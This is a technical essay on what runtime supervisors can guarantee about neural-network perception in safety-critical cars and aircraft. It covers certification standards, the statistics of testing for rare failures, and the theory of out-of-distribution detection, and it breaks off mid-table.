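# What a runtime supervisor can and cannot guarantee about a neural network in a safety-critical system

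## Safety certification, neural networks and the supervisor

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numerical weights rather than written instructions. A training procedure adjusts those weights until the program gives good answers on a large set of examples. Cars, trains and aircraft increasingly use deep neural networks (networks with many layers) to interpret camera images and other sensor signals, for instance to detect pedestrians or runways. For some of these tasks, engineers have no other method. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives pedestrian detection in colour images as an example.

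A runtime supervisor, also called a monitor, safety cage or guard, is a separate component that checks a neural network's inputs or outputs during operation and accepts or rejects them. After a rejection, the system switches to a fallback, such as braking, using a simpler controller or alerting a person. The supervisor is meant to allow a safety-critical system to use a network that would be too unreliable alone.

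### What certification asks for

Aviation has the most explicit rules. Under *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance on system safety for transport aircraft, an applicant for certification classes each failure condition by its effect, from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic", and shows that the worse conditions are correspondingly rarer. Catastrophic conditions must be "extremely improbable", which means a rate far too low for a normal test campaign to observe. The FAA treats such figures as a supplement to engineering judgement. It also tells designers to assume that any single component will fail, however unlikely that is, and to make sure that the failure is not catastrophic. Failures that nobody can show to be independent count as a single failure, so a network and a supervisor that both go wrong on the same strange image may count as one.

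The central standard for cars is ISO 26262, which covers the functional safety of road vehicles. Developers list hazardous events and give each one an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. The level depends on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. It sets how rigorous the development must be, so describing it as a tolerable failure rate for each hazard is only loosely accurate for software. *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2012), a review presented for the US Department of Transportation, counted it as a strength that the standard does not tie software ASILs to failure rates, because software does not wear out and its faults are design errors. Failure rates do matter for a neural network, however, because some wrong answers are part of its normal operation.

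In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) simulated a car that brakes by itself for pedestrians and identified two potentially fatal hazards. The car may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian ("ghost braking"). A driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian, but has no chance to counteract sudden ghost braking.

The developer then writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) shows how to extend this argument to a learned component. For example, a car must avoid hitting pedestrians, so when it is 50 metres from a crossing, its detector must identify the people on or near the crossing in their correct position. The rectangle the network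 draws around each pedestrian may therefore be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest one that holds the whole pedestrian. The developer must justify how each requirement follows from the one before and supply evidence that the network meets the last one. AMLAS also allows a lighter burden on the learned component where other, non-learned components provide redundancy, and developers add a supervisor to try to use this allowance.

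### Where a trained network does not fit

ISO 26262 assumes that developers can specify a component fully, refine the specification into code, and check each refinement against the level above it. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) found that machine learning breaks this assumption. The training set replaces the specification, but it is necessarily incomplete and may contain few dangerous cases, because these are often rare. More fundamentally, nobody knows how to write down what a pedestrian looks like, which is one reason to use a network.

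Partial specifications are possible. Salay and colleagues suggest the requirement that a pedestrian be less than nine feet tall, which can filter out some false detections but falls far short of defining a correct one. Parts of the standard also still apply, including tests that treat a component as a black box and some deliberate fault injection. But of the 34 techniques the standard lists for individual software units, about 40% do not apply to a learned component at all, and many others need adapting.

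Code review does not work for neural networks. A reviewer can read a braking routine and notice a wrong comparison, but *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019) points out that a modern network may consist of hundreds of millions of weights that have no individual meaning. Coverage testing also fails, though less obviously. In ordinary software it measures how much of the code the tests have exercised, so an unvisited branch could hide a fault. A typical image network runs much the same arithmetic on every image, and a single photograph can exercise nearly all the code. Researchers therefore tried counting which neurons the tests activate, but *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) reports that preliminary experiments found no significant correlation between such measures and a network's performance or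 its resistance to deliberately manipulated inputs. High neuron coverage might only mean that the test set shares the biases of the training set.

Further training changes a network's weights, and *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) concludes that this makes earlier proofs and validations obsolete. Newer standards address AI or autonomous products directly, including ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448 and UL 4600, which *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) lists, but they do not make it easier to specify what a pedestrian is.

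Salay and colleagues concluded that, at high integrity levels, more or better training data will probably never bring the error rate low enough. They therefore argued that the standard should require fault tolerance, meaning that designers would assume the network will err and design the rest of the system to withstand its errors.

### How a supervisor works

In the braking car, the network computes an answer from a camera image $x$. The supervisor computes an anomaly score $s(x)$, which is meant to be high when the answer should not be trusted, and compares it with a threshold $\tau$. If $s(x) \le \tau$, the supervisor accepts the answer and the car acts on it. Otherwise, the supervisor rejects the answer and the fallback takes over.

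One of the simplest scores needs only the network's own output. A classifier usually ends by assigning each class a number $p_i$ between 0 and 1, with all the numbers adding up to 1. Henriksson and colleagues tried the score

$$s(x) = 1 - \max_i p_i.$$

Suppose the network gives 0.96 to "pedestrian", 0.03 to "cyclist" and 0.01 to "background". The score is one minus the highest output, or 0.04. For outputs of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, it is 0.50. A threshold of 0.3 would accept the first answer and reject the second. This supervisor can also accept wrong answers, because networks can be wrong with high confidence, which Ferreira and colleagues list among the main obstacles to certifying them. Other supervisors compare the image, or the network's internal activity, with the images or activity from training.

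The residual hazard is the percentage of all cases where the network is wrong and the supervisor accepts its answer. The availability cost is the percentage of all cases where the network is right and the supervisor rejects its answer. Suppose a network gets 200 of 10,000 images wrong, and its supervisor rejects 150 of those errors along with 490 of the 9,800 correct answers. The supervisor has caught three quarters of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the residual hazard is still 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%, and the availability cost is 4.9%. Lowering the threshold for rejection reduces the residual hazard and raises the availability cost. Both figures also depend on the operational profile, which is how often different situations occur in real use. If night driving is rare in the test images and common on the road, neither test figure applies to real use.

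How a supervisor is built matters as much as its score. A conventional guard has no learned part, so engineers can build and verify it like other safety-critical software. Such a guard may be enough for a factory robot, where it compares the braking distance with the distance to whatever a laser detects. Ferreira and colleagues object that on a road, a simple laser signal cannot distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it should perhaps only slow down. Stopping for everything would make the car almost useless. A learned supervisor, which depends on machine learning or on statistics fitted to training data, can in principle draw finer distinctions, but it also lacks a specification, which is what made the network hard to certify. Henriksson and colleagues propose a compromise in which a learned supervisor hands over to a "safe track" built without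 machine learning. Conventional methods can certify the safe track, but the learned supervisor still decides when to switch to it.

### The fallback and the clock

Detecting an error protects people only if the system then responds safely and in time. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) requires that a handover to the fallback create no new hazard and finish within the fault-tolerant time interval, which is roughly the time between a fault and the harm it would cause. The paper asks developers to record how long the system takes to detect the fault, start the fallback and reach a minimal-risk condition.

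A supervisor can have very little time to act. Borg and colleagues require their network to recognise a pedestrian once the predicted time to collision drops below four seconds. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), that is a distance of 60 metres. Full braking at 7.5 m/s² stops the car in 15 metres, which leaves three seconds for everything that must happen before braking starts. A gentler fallback at 3 m/s² needs 37.5 metres and leaves 1.5 seconds. At ten images per second, a supervisor that waits for five suspicious images in a row uses a third of that time.

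The choice of fallback also determines which hazard the supervisor's mistakes contribute to. If the car brakes hard after every rejection, each false alarm makes it brake needlessly. Borg and colleagues' supervisor instead discards apparent pedestrians that do not resemble the training data, so a false alarm can suppress braking for a real person. Handing over to the driver also carries a risk, since drivers who trust the automation may stop watching the road and lose skill. Salay and colleagues wanted ISO 26262 to recognise this hazard.

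A fail-safe fallback stops the car, a fail-degraded one keeps it moving within limits (long enough to reach the hard shoulder, for example), and a fail-operational one has enough redundancy to continue normal operation. Shinde and colleagues warn that the fallback available when it is needed may be worse than the one designed, for instance if the shoulder is blocked or the car has lost track of its exact position.

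Engineers can sometimes use control theory to prove that a fallback will work. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a controller that always keeps a backup plan ready. The plan provably reaches a safe set of states within a fixed number of steps, for every disturbance and perception error that the model allows. The controller can keep finding such plans as long as the supervisor has not missed a perception fault. The proof therefore depends on the supervisor, and a safety case has to cover the whole chain from perception to fallback.

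### Three sets of inputs that are easy to confuse

What should a supervisor reject? Three answers are in circulation.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as weather, place and speed, under which the system is meant to work. People write it down in advance. The training distribution is the statistical source from which the training examples came, and an input unlike those it produces is out-of-distribution (OOD). The model scope is the set of inputs on which one particular network gives an acceptable answer. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define it formally. If $f(x)$ is the network's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the true one, the model scope is

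$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}.$$

Retrain the network and this set changes, even if the road and the photographs stay the same.

Suppose the braking car's ODD is country roads by daylight in any season, and its training images come from summer.

| Input | In the ODD? | In the training distribution? | In the model scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian in a heavy winter coat, whom the network finds | yes | no | yes |
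| An ordinary summer pedestrian, whom the network misses | yes | yes | no |
| A dog on the road, when the network has no class for dogs | yes | no | no |
| A city street of a kind that slipped into the training images, read correctly | no | yes | yes |

Such mismatches occur in real datasets. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked 12,212 training images for a runway detector against a written ODD for landing. Only 64% lay inside it, and they removed the rest before training. Guérin and colleagues tested a network on small photographs of animals and vehicles. It classified 93.7% of the ordinary test images correctly, so about 6% of familiar images lay outside its scope. As they brightened the images in steps, accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. No step in that series marks the point where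 an image becomes out-of-distribution.

They conclude that researchers should judge supervisors by whether they catch the network's errors, and that an input's unfamiliarity is at best a stand-in for error. This is hard to dispute as a standard for evaluation, but a supervisor on the road can't apply it, because the true answer isn't available there. For this reason, Dario and colleagues call the model scope purely theoretical, and they keep all three ideas, each with its own kind of supervisor. One checks written rules about operating conditions, such as the aircraft's position and angle, and is the easiest to verify. Another looks for unfamiliar images before the network runs, and a third inspects the network's internal values or its output. The vocabulary has not settled. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an input "out-of-model-scope"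 when the network's internal representation lacks the features its answer should rest on, whether or not the answer is right.

### Four meanings of "guarantee"

Claims about supervisors often use the word "guarantee", and it covers at least four different things.

A *test score* is the result on a fixed collection of examples, such as the share of errors caught, and it describes only those examples. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) stress in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a strong benchmark result for one model does not establish that the complete system behaves correctly, or that it fails safely when conditions change. Similarly, tuning a threshold on test images shows only how well it works on those images.

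A *statistical bound* extends beyond the examples to the population they were drawn from. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) expresses it as a failure probability of at most $\delta$, with confidence $1-\alpha$, after a stated number of samples. This is much closer to what a certifier wants, although a very small $\delta$ requires an enormous number of samples. The bound no longer holds when conditions leave the range the samples covered. *Bounding the Black Box* relies on a runtime supervisor to detect this and start a minimum-risk manoeuvre, so the bound on the network depends on the supervisor. However, *CUBICS* (2026) observes that runtime monitors typically report only whether a constraint is violated, without a quantified failure probability.

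An *average-case theorem* is proved mathematically rather than established by trials of a finished system. It limits how often a method errs on average, given an assumption about how the data arise. The assumption is usually that the data in operation resemble the training data, which is in doubt when an unfamiliar input arrives. The average can also hide poor performance in less common conditions. Suppose a detector finds 99.5% of pedestrians by day and 80% at dusk, and one pedestrian in twenty appears at dusk. It finds 98.5% overall, so a theorem guaranteeing an average of at least 98% would be true even though the detector misses one in five pedestrians at dusk.

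A *proof for every case within a model* leaves no exceptions among the situations that the model describes. One example is the backup plan that always reaches a safe state. Another is exhaustive checking. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes rounding the inputs to a finite grid, running the network on every allowed input and correcting every discrepancy. This works when the inputs are a handful of numbers, but a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about $10^{1888}$ possible values. As for other methods of proof, Ullrich and colleagues judged in 2024 that formal safety proofs for complex AI systems could not be expected at that stage. Proofs are more practical for the simpler parts around the network, but they cover only what the model includes. A proof that the car stops for every pedestrian on its list of detected objects does not cover a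 pedestrian the camera network failed to detect.

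## How much testing can prove about rare failures

The simplest statistical bound applies to a system that has passed every test so far. It gives the number of tests needed to support a claim about rare failures. For the failure rates required in aviation, that is far more tests than anyone could run.

### The zero-failure bound

Let $p$ be the probability that a system fails a single test, and assume that the tests are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. The chance of passing $n$ tests in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large, a long clean run is unlikely. At 95% confidence, an engineer rules out every value of $p$ that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value satisfies

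$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A run of 300 passes therefore supports a claim that the failure probability is at most about 1%. Lowering that limit tenfold, to 0.1%, takes ten times as many passes, or 3,000. If one of $n$ tests fails and the engineers leave the system unchanged, the limit rises from about $3/n$ to $4.7/n$. If they repair the system, the count starts again because the earlier tests were of a different system. For a system that runs continuously, $t$ hours without failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most about $3/t$ per hour.

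Aviation's usual limit on catastrophic failures is $10^{-9}$ per hour. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) traces this limit to the rule that such a failure should not be expected in the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type. For a modern type, that operating life is 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each. Showing that a system meets the limit would take three billion hours of operation without such a failure, by the zero-failure bound. That is about 340,000 years for one aircraft, or about 340 years for a thousand copies running day and night.

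The same problem applies to cars. Bloomfield and Rushby put the fatal accident rate in the United States at a little over ten per billion miles. A self-driving car would have to cover three billion miles without a death, all with the same software, to show that it is ten times safer. They suspect that the public would want it to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than a human driver, and showing that it is 1,000 times safer would take about 300 billion miles.

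### Two results from 1993

Two 1993 papers showed that testing alone cannot support such claims for software. Both predate modern neural networks, but their arguments do not depend on how the software works inside.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean test record implies about the future. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the unknown failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. Their observer begins with no opinion and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After $t_0$ hours without failure, the chance of surviving a further $t$ hours is

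$$P(\text{no failure for } t \text{ more hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

When $t = t_0$, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has even odds of running for another 1,000, and about one chance in 1,000 of running for another million. Even odds of a billion hours without failure require observing the program for a billion failure-free hours first.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that complete ignorance is unrealistic, so they also considered an observer with prior beliefs about the system. Suppose the system must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test lasts only 1,000 hours. In one of their examples, an observer who ends the test convinced that the system meets this requirement must already have put that chance at 46% before the test, which therefore added only four percentage points. They did not think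 the aviation target was absurd, however. Even at $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years from just one of the many critical systems on board.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long a tester should expect to wait to see a single failure. If the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight is $10^{-9}$, the average time between failures is $10^{10}$ hours. The expected wait is therefore 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

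They then examined two ways to shorten the wait. The first is to fix bugs as they appear, fit a curve to the falling failure rate, and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

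The other is to test faster than real time. This can work for a system that rarely receives input. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days are enough. But a flight-control system and the camera network in a braking car each receive ten or more inputs a second, so tests of that length would save no time. Butler and Finelli added that the tester has to establish whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

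Computing has since become cheap enough for enormous simulated tests. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that this had moved the limits, but argued that the doubt now lay with the simulator and the procedure that judges each result. They also rejected a common reading of their earlier paper, that no software could support a claim better than about $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$. The claim a test can support depends on the system and the evidence available for it.

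### What makes a test count

The $3/n$ rule holds only under conditions that are hard to meet even for ordinary software. Bloomfield and Rushby require testers to know the operational profile accurately and to select cases from it at random. The test oracle, used to judge each result, must be correct, and the future must resemble the past.

Successive images from a camera are not independent tests. At ten images a second, an hour of driving yields 36,000 images, but if the car meets 40 pedestrians in that hour, the images count as closer to 40 tests. The oracle is often a person who labels the images. If that person overlooks half of the pedestrians that the network misses, $n$ tests with no recorded failures support a bound of $6/n$ instead of $3/n$. The developer would need a better oracle to find out how many failures the first one overlooked.

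A test result from one city can be invalid in another, even if the network hasn't changed. Suppose the network fails once in 100,000 encounters by day and once in 1,000 at night. If 1% of encounters in the test city happen at night, the overall failure probability there is about 2 in 100,000. In a city where 30% happen at night, it is about 31 in 100,000, roughly fifteen times as high. If the new city also has unfamiliar crossings or clothing, the day and night figures themselves may be wrong.

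Retraining changes the network being tested. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a bad repair can make software worse by an unlimited amount, so the only way to regain confidence from testing is to run the repaired version for a long time. In ordinary software, an engineer can read the change and argue that it doesn't affect most of the program, but can't do this with retrained weights. A developer who retrains monthly and runs 100 test cars for 700 hours each month collects 70,000 hours per version. If nothing goes wrong, the bound on the failure rate is about one failure in 23,000 hours. It doesn't improve from month to month, because the earlier hours were driven with networks that are no longer in use.

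### Counting a supervisor's misses

The same arithmetic applies to a supervisor, but only the network's errors can test whether the supervisor catches them. To show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1 in 1,000 errors, a developer needs about 3,000 network errors with no misses. The earlier example had 10,000 images but only 200 network errors. Even if the supervisor had rejected all 200, the developer could conclude only that it misses at most about 1.5% of errors, at the same confidence level.

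Errors become scarce as the network improves. Suppose it errs once in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion that calls for an answer, such as an encounter with a pedestrian. Collecting 3,000 errors then takes about 30 million demands, and someone has to correctly judge the network's answer to each one. At twenty encounters an hour, that is 1.5 million hours of driving, or about 170 years for one car driving nonstop.

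| The network errs once in | Demands needed to collect 3,000 errors | Residual hazard if the supervisor misses 1 error in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 demands | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 demands | 30 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 million demands | 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

The last column multiplies the network's error rate by the supervisor's miss rate. This is valid because the developer measured the miss rate on the network's errors. Multiplying the failure rates of two separately tested channels requires a further assumption.

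A developer could also test the network and supervisor together as a single black box. Showing a residual hazard of 1 in 10 million would again require 30 million demands under the zero-failure bound. A good supervisor makes the system safer, but it doesn't reduce the testing needed to demonstrate a given level of safety.

A developer can collect 3,000 errors quickly by darkening images, adding artificial fog or selecting hard cases. Testing on these errors can expose a weak supervisor, but the 1-in-1,000 figure would not apply to real driving, where errors occur in different proportions. For example, a supervisor might reject every artificially fogged image and still accept the network's answer when the network fails to detect a person in a grey coat against a grey wall.

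False alarms are much easier to measure than misses, since nearly every demand produces a correct answer that the supervisor might wrongly reject. A developer will usually know how much the supervisor reduces availability long before knowing the residual hazard from misses. The developer must also restart the count of misses after retraining the network, because the new version makes different errors, and after moving the supervisor's threshold in response to a miss.

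### Starting from prior confidence

Certified aircraft have a good safety record, although nobody tests their software for a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby's explanation is that engineers first examine the system's design and construction until they are confident that it contains few or no faults, and tests then add to that confidence. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this earlier confidence with the test results. Bloomfield and Rushby write that if engineers are 95% confident that the system has no faults, then $n$ hours without failure make another $10n$ failure-free hours likely.

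A simple version of the calculation shows how much of this comes from the tests. Let $\theta$ be the prior confidence that the system has no faults and so never fails. If it does have faults, it fails at some unknown rate $\lambda$. After $n$ clean hours, the chance of a further $m$ clean hours is

$$\frac{\theta + (1-\theta)\,e^{-\lambda (n+m)}}{\theta + (1-\theta)\,e^{-\lambda n}}.$$

The method is conservative because it uses whichever $\lambda$ makes this chance smallest. For $m = 10n$, the results are:

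| Prior confidence in no faults | Worst-case chance of $10n$ clean hours, with no tests | The same, after $n$ clean hours |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 10% | 10% | 16% |

Most of the final confidence comes from what was believed before testing. Tests add more confidence to short forecasts. With a 95% prior probability that the system never fails, and $n$ hours of testing without a failure, the worst-case probability that it runs for the next $n$ hours without failing is nearly 99%.

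Bootstrapping builds on this by extending the claim in stages. A fleet may need $10^9$ safe hours over its lifetime, but only about $10^5$ in its first year, when few vehicles are in service. With the tenfold multiplier, $10^4$ hours of testing are enough to begin. A safe first year then supports a forecast of $10^6$ hours, and so on. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021) applies the idea to autonomous vehicles, but only to show that accidents are unlikely in the early phases of operation.

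Without the prior confidence, the scheme fails at the first step. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who starts from ignorance and sees $10^4$ failure-free hours should give only a one-in-eleven chance that the next $10^5$ hours will also be failure-free. The scheme therefore needs a basis for a figure such as 95%. One possible basis is the record of the development method. If a method has succeeded in all $k$ previous projects, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at $(k+1)/(k+2)$. Reaching 95% takes 18 successes out of 18, and each of those products needs a very long service record before anyone can count it as a success.

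Engineers have no such prior confidence in a neural network. A network that misreads some familiar images certainly has faults, so $\theta$ is zero, and the worst case in the formula is zero however long the tests ran. Assuming instead that the failure rate is very low would presuppose what the tests were supposed to establish. A learned supervisor has the same problem, but a conventional guard, which engineers can inspect, does not. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly consider the necessary understanding infeasible for machine learning at present, and rely on guards and layered defences around it.

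Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety engineer, objects to bootstrapping on public roads, which means using early accident-free driving to justify more driving. In the talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argued that it exposes other road users to undue risk. He made the same objection to "probably perfect" arguments, which start from confidence that the system has no faults, and to software updates that a company releases to a few vehicles first. In his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he concluded that "safety testing" without a driver is unsafe. He would rather bootstrap on the safety case than on vehicle testing.

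Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Koopman accepts bootstrapping when it rests on justified prior confidence, citing his other work. The talk's criticism of "probably perfect" arguments suggests that the disagreement is wider. They concede that early users face a higher estimated risk than later ones, but defend this as ethical because the risk is tolerable from the start. That defence depends on how well justified the prior confidence is, and other road users have not agreed to accept that risk. In a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini listed the ethics of transferring risk between current and future users among the open questions. He wrote that the hard part at certification is telling whether a new type will have a low accident rate or will kill many passengers before engineers fix its defects.

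### Certificates and context-dependent estimates

Two proposals from 2026 try to obtain usable numbers for neural networks without any prior confidence that they are free of faults.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl want a regulator to set the failure probability that a developer's statistical bound must meet. Their example is an automatic braking system with a target of $10^{-9}$ per operational hour. They state that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance the sample size needed for this target at 99% confidence, but they do not give the figure.

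Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of $n$ independent results, each between 0 and 1, is likely to lie from the true average. If $\hat p$ is the observed failure rate and $p$ the true one, then

$$P(p \ge \hat p + \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

In the best case, the developer sees no failures, and the margin $\varepsilon$ can be as large as the whole target $\delta = 10^{-9}$. For the right-hand side to be at most 0.01,

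$$n \ge \frac{\ln 100}{2\delta^2} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18}.$$

The zero-failure bound at the same confidence needs $\ln 100/\delta$, or about $4.6 \times 10^{9}$ tests, which is 500 million times fewer. At ten images a second, the tests would take 15 years instead of 7.3 billion. Hoeffding's inequality needs so many more tests because it has to hold for any results between 0 and 1, including ones that vary far more than a long string of successes. At $10^{-9}$, no network could pass a test based on it. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and warn that developers may have to abandon adequate networks because of it.

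The fifteen-year estimate is also too optimistic because it treats the target as a probability per image. Levy and Perl set the target per hour, and an hour contains 36,000 images. If any wrong image counts as a failure, the target per image is about $2.8 \times 10^{-14}$, and the zero-failure bound is again 4.6 billion hours.

The proposed method takes an image that the network classifies correctly, adds many small random disturbances, and records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong class. It then fits a normal distribution to these scores and estimates the probability of an error from the tail of the curve, so it does not have to wait for failures to occur. It averages these estimates over many images and applies Hoeffding's inequality to the average.

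This procedure can produce a very small probability without anyone having observed a failure, but the result depends on the curve being right far beyond the data. Butler and Finelli warned against this kind of extrapolation. Levy and Perl report a check in which the method came within 0.17 percentage points of the true value. That is accurate enough for a robustness of about 94%, but the error is more than a million times larger than $10^{-9}$. The method also starts only from images that the network gets right, so a pedestrian whom the network misses in the original photograph is left out of the calculation. The certificate therefore describes how well correct answers withstand disturbance and omits the errors that a supervisor most needs to catch.

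In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp make the more modest proposal of dividing the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and estimating the failure rate in each. The data can come from tests or from shadow mode, in which the network runs in a vehicle without influencing it. The overall failure rate is the average of these estimates, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

Herd and colleagues tried this on an object detector and a public collection of driving images. The detector found 16,101 of 24,650 labelled people, or 65%. It also found 65% on clear days, but the estimate was 58% for rainy nights and 25% for fog at dawn or dusk. The fog estimate rests on 22 people, of whom the detector found five. The method adds two imaginary results to each situation, by default one success and one failure, so the fog estimate is $(5+1)/(22+2)$. When they changed the starting assumption from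 pessimistic to optimistic, the fog estimate rose from 22% to 28%, but the clear-day estimate barely changed.

This addresses part of the new-city problem. If fog is more common there, the developer can change the weights and keep the separate estimates, as long as fog affects the camera in the same way. It does not make rare failures easier to measure. Even if the detector had found all 22 people in the fog, the zero-failure bound on its miss rate in fog would still be about 13%. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations, and showing a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 in each would take about three million tests without a failure, many of them in combinations of weather and light that seldom occur. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this growth, and note that their method gives old evidence the same weight as new even if the network's performance has drifted. The overall figure also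 leaves out any situation that nobody listed.

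## What theory says about recognising unfamiliar inputs

Developers can slowly collect some of a network's errors, but unfamiliar inputs are harder to collect because nobody knows in advance what will turn up on the road. Many learned supervisors therefore train on familiar data alone and reject whatever looks different. Learning theory has results on when this can work.

### The formal problem

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, start with training examples drawn independently from a familiar distribution $D_{in}$. In operation, a share $\pi$ of the inputs comes from another distribution, $D_{out}$. The learner has no examples from $D_{out}$ and does not know $\pi$. It must produce a rule that labels familiar inputs correctly and rejects the others. If every mistake counts equally, the rule's expected error is

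$$R = (1-\pi)\,R_{in} + \pi\,R_{out},$$

where $R_{in}$ is its error rate on familiar inputs and $R_{out}$ is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it accepts.

The developer chooses a set of candidate rules, such as all those that a network of a given size can express, and a set of possible pairs $(D_{in}, D_{out})$. The problem is *learnable* if a single training algorithm, given enough familiar data, gets as close as desired to the error rate of the best candidate rule, whichever pair is the true one. If the best rule is wrong 5% of the time, the algorithm only has to approach 5%.

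### Why overlap makes it impossible

Fang and colleagues derive a condition that every learnable case must meet:

$$\inf R = (1-\pi)\inf R_{in} + \pi\inf R_{out},$$

where $\inf$ means the lowest error that the candidate rules can reach or approach. One rule must do as well on familiar inputs as a rule chosen only for them, and reject unfamiliar inputs as well as a rule chosen only for that. This generally fails when the two distributions overlap, meaning that some inputs could come from either.

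Suppose a supervisor can tell only whether an image is clear, hazy or foggy. Among familiar images, 80% are clear and 20% are hazy. Among unfamiliar images, 40% are hazy and 60% are foggy. The supervisor can safely accept clear images and reject foggy ones, but it will make mistakes whether it accepts or rejects hazy ones.

| Treatment of hazy images | Familiar images rejected | Unfamiliar images accepted | Total error if 10% are unfamiliar | Total error if 50% are unfamiliar |
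|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0% | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Reject | 20% | 0% | 18% | 10% |

The condition would require a total error of zero, which neither rule achieves. The better rule also depends on how common unfamiliar images are and how many of them are hazy. Another million familiar images would make the 20% figure more precise, but both of those numbers would still be unknown.

Fang and colleagues prove that if the two distributions are unrestricted, the problem is not learnable for any set of rules that offers a real choice about what to reject. They also prove that, even without overlap, it is not learnable for a set of rules with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. This second theorem assumes that for any given input, some rule rejects it, and that there is no limit to how many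 inputs a rule can accept. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension is normally enough to make a problem learnable, and common neural networks have one.

Similar theorems hold for the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem by postponing the choice of threshold.

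There are exceptions. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite, the task can be learned with rules built from fully connected networks. Digital images are finite in number, but for a single familiar class the candidate rules must include almost every way of dividing the images into accepted and rejected. With $10^{1888}$ possible images, no practical network could represent all those divisions.

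A more useful exception applies when there are finitely many familiar distributions. The task is then learnable exactly when one rule can be nearly the best both on the familiar data and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues expect this to hold for images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style, but they conclude that we should not expect a universal detector. A braking car also meets unfamiliar inputs that differ less clearly, such as a pedestrian carrying a mattress on an otherwise ordinary street.

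### Learnable, but with no sample size fixed in advance

Detectors often do reasonably well on benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with these theorems. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, attribute part of this discrepancy to how learnability is defined. Fang and colleagues require *uniform* learnability, meaning that a developer can calculate, before collecting any data, how many examples will be enough for every pair of distributions under consideration. Under *non-uniform* learnability, the algorithm still eventually stops and returns a good rule, but the number of examples it needs depends on the unknown distribution.

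This turns several negative results positive:

| What the developer knows | Learnable eventually? | Sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
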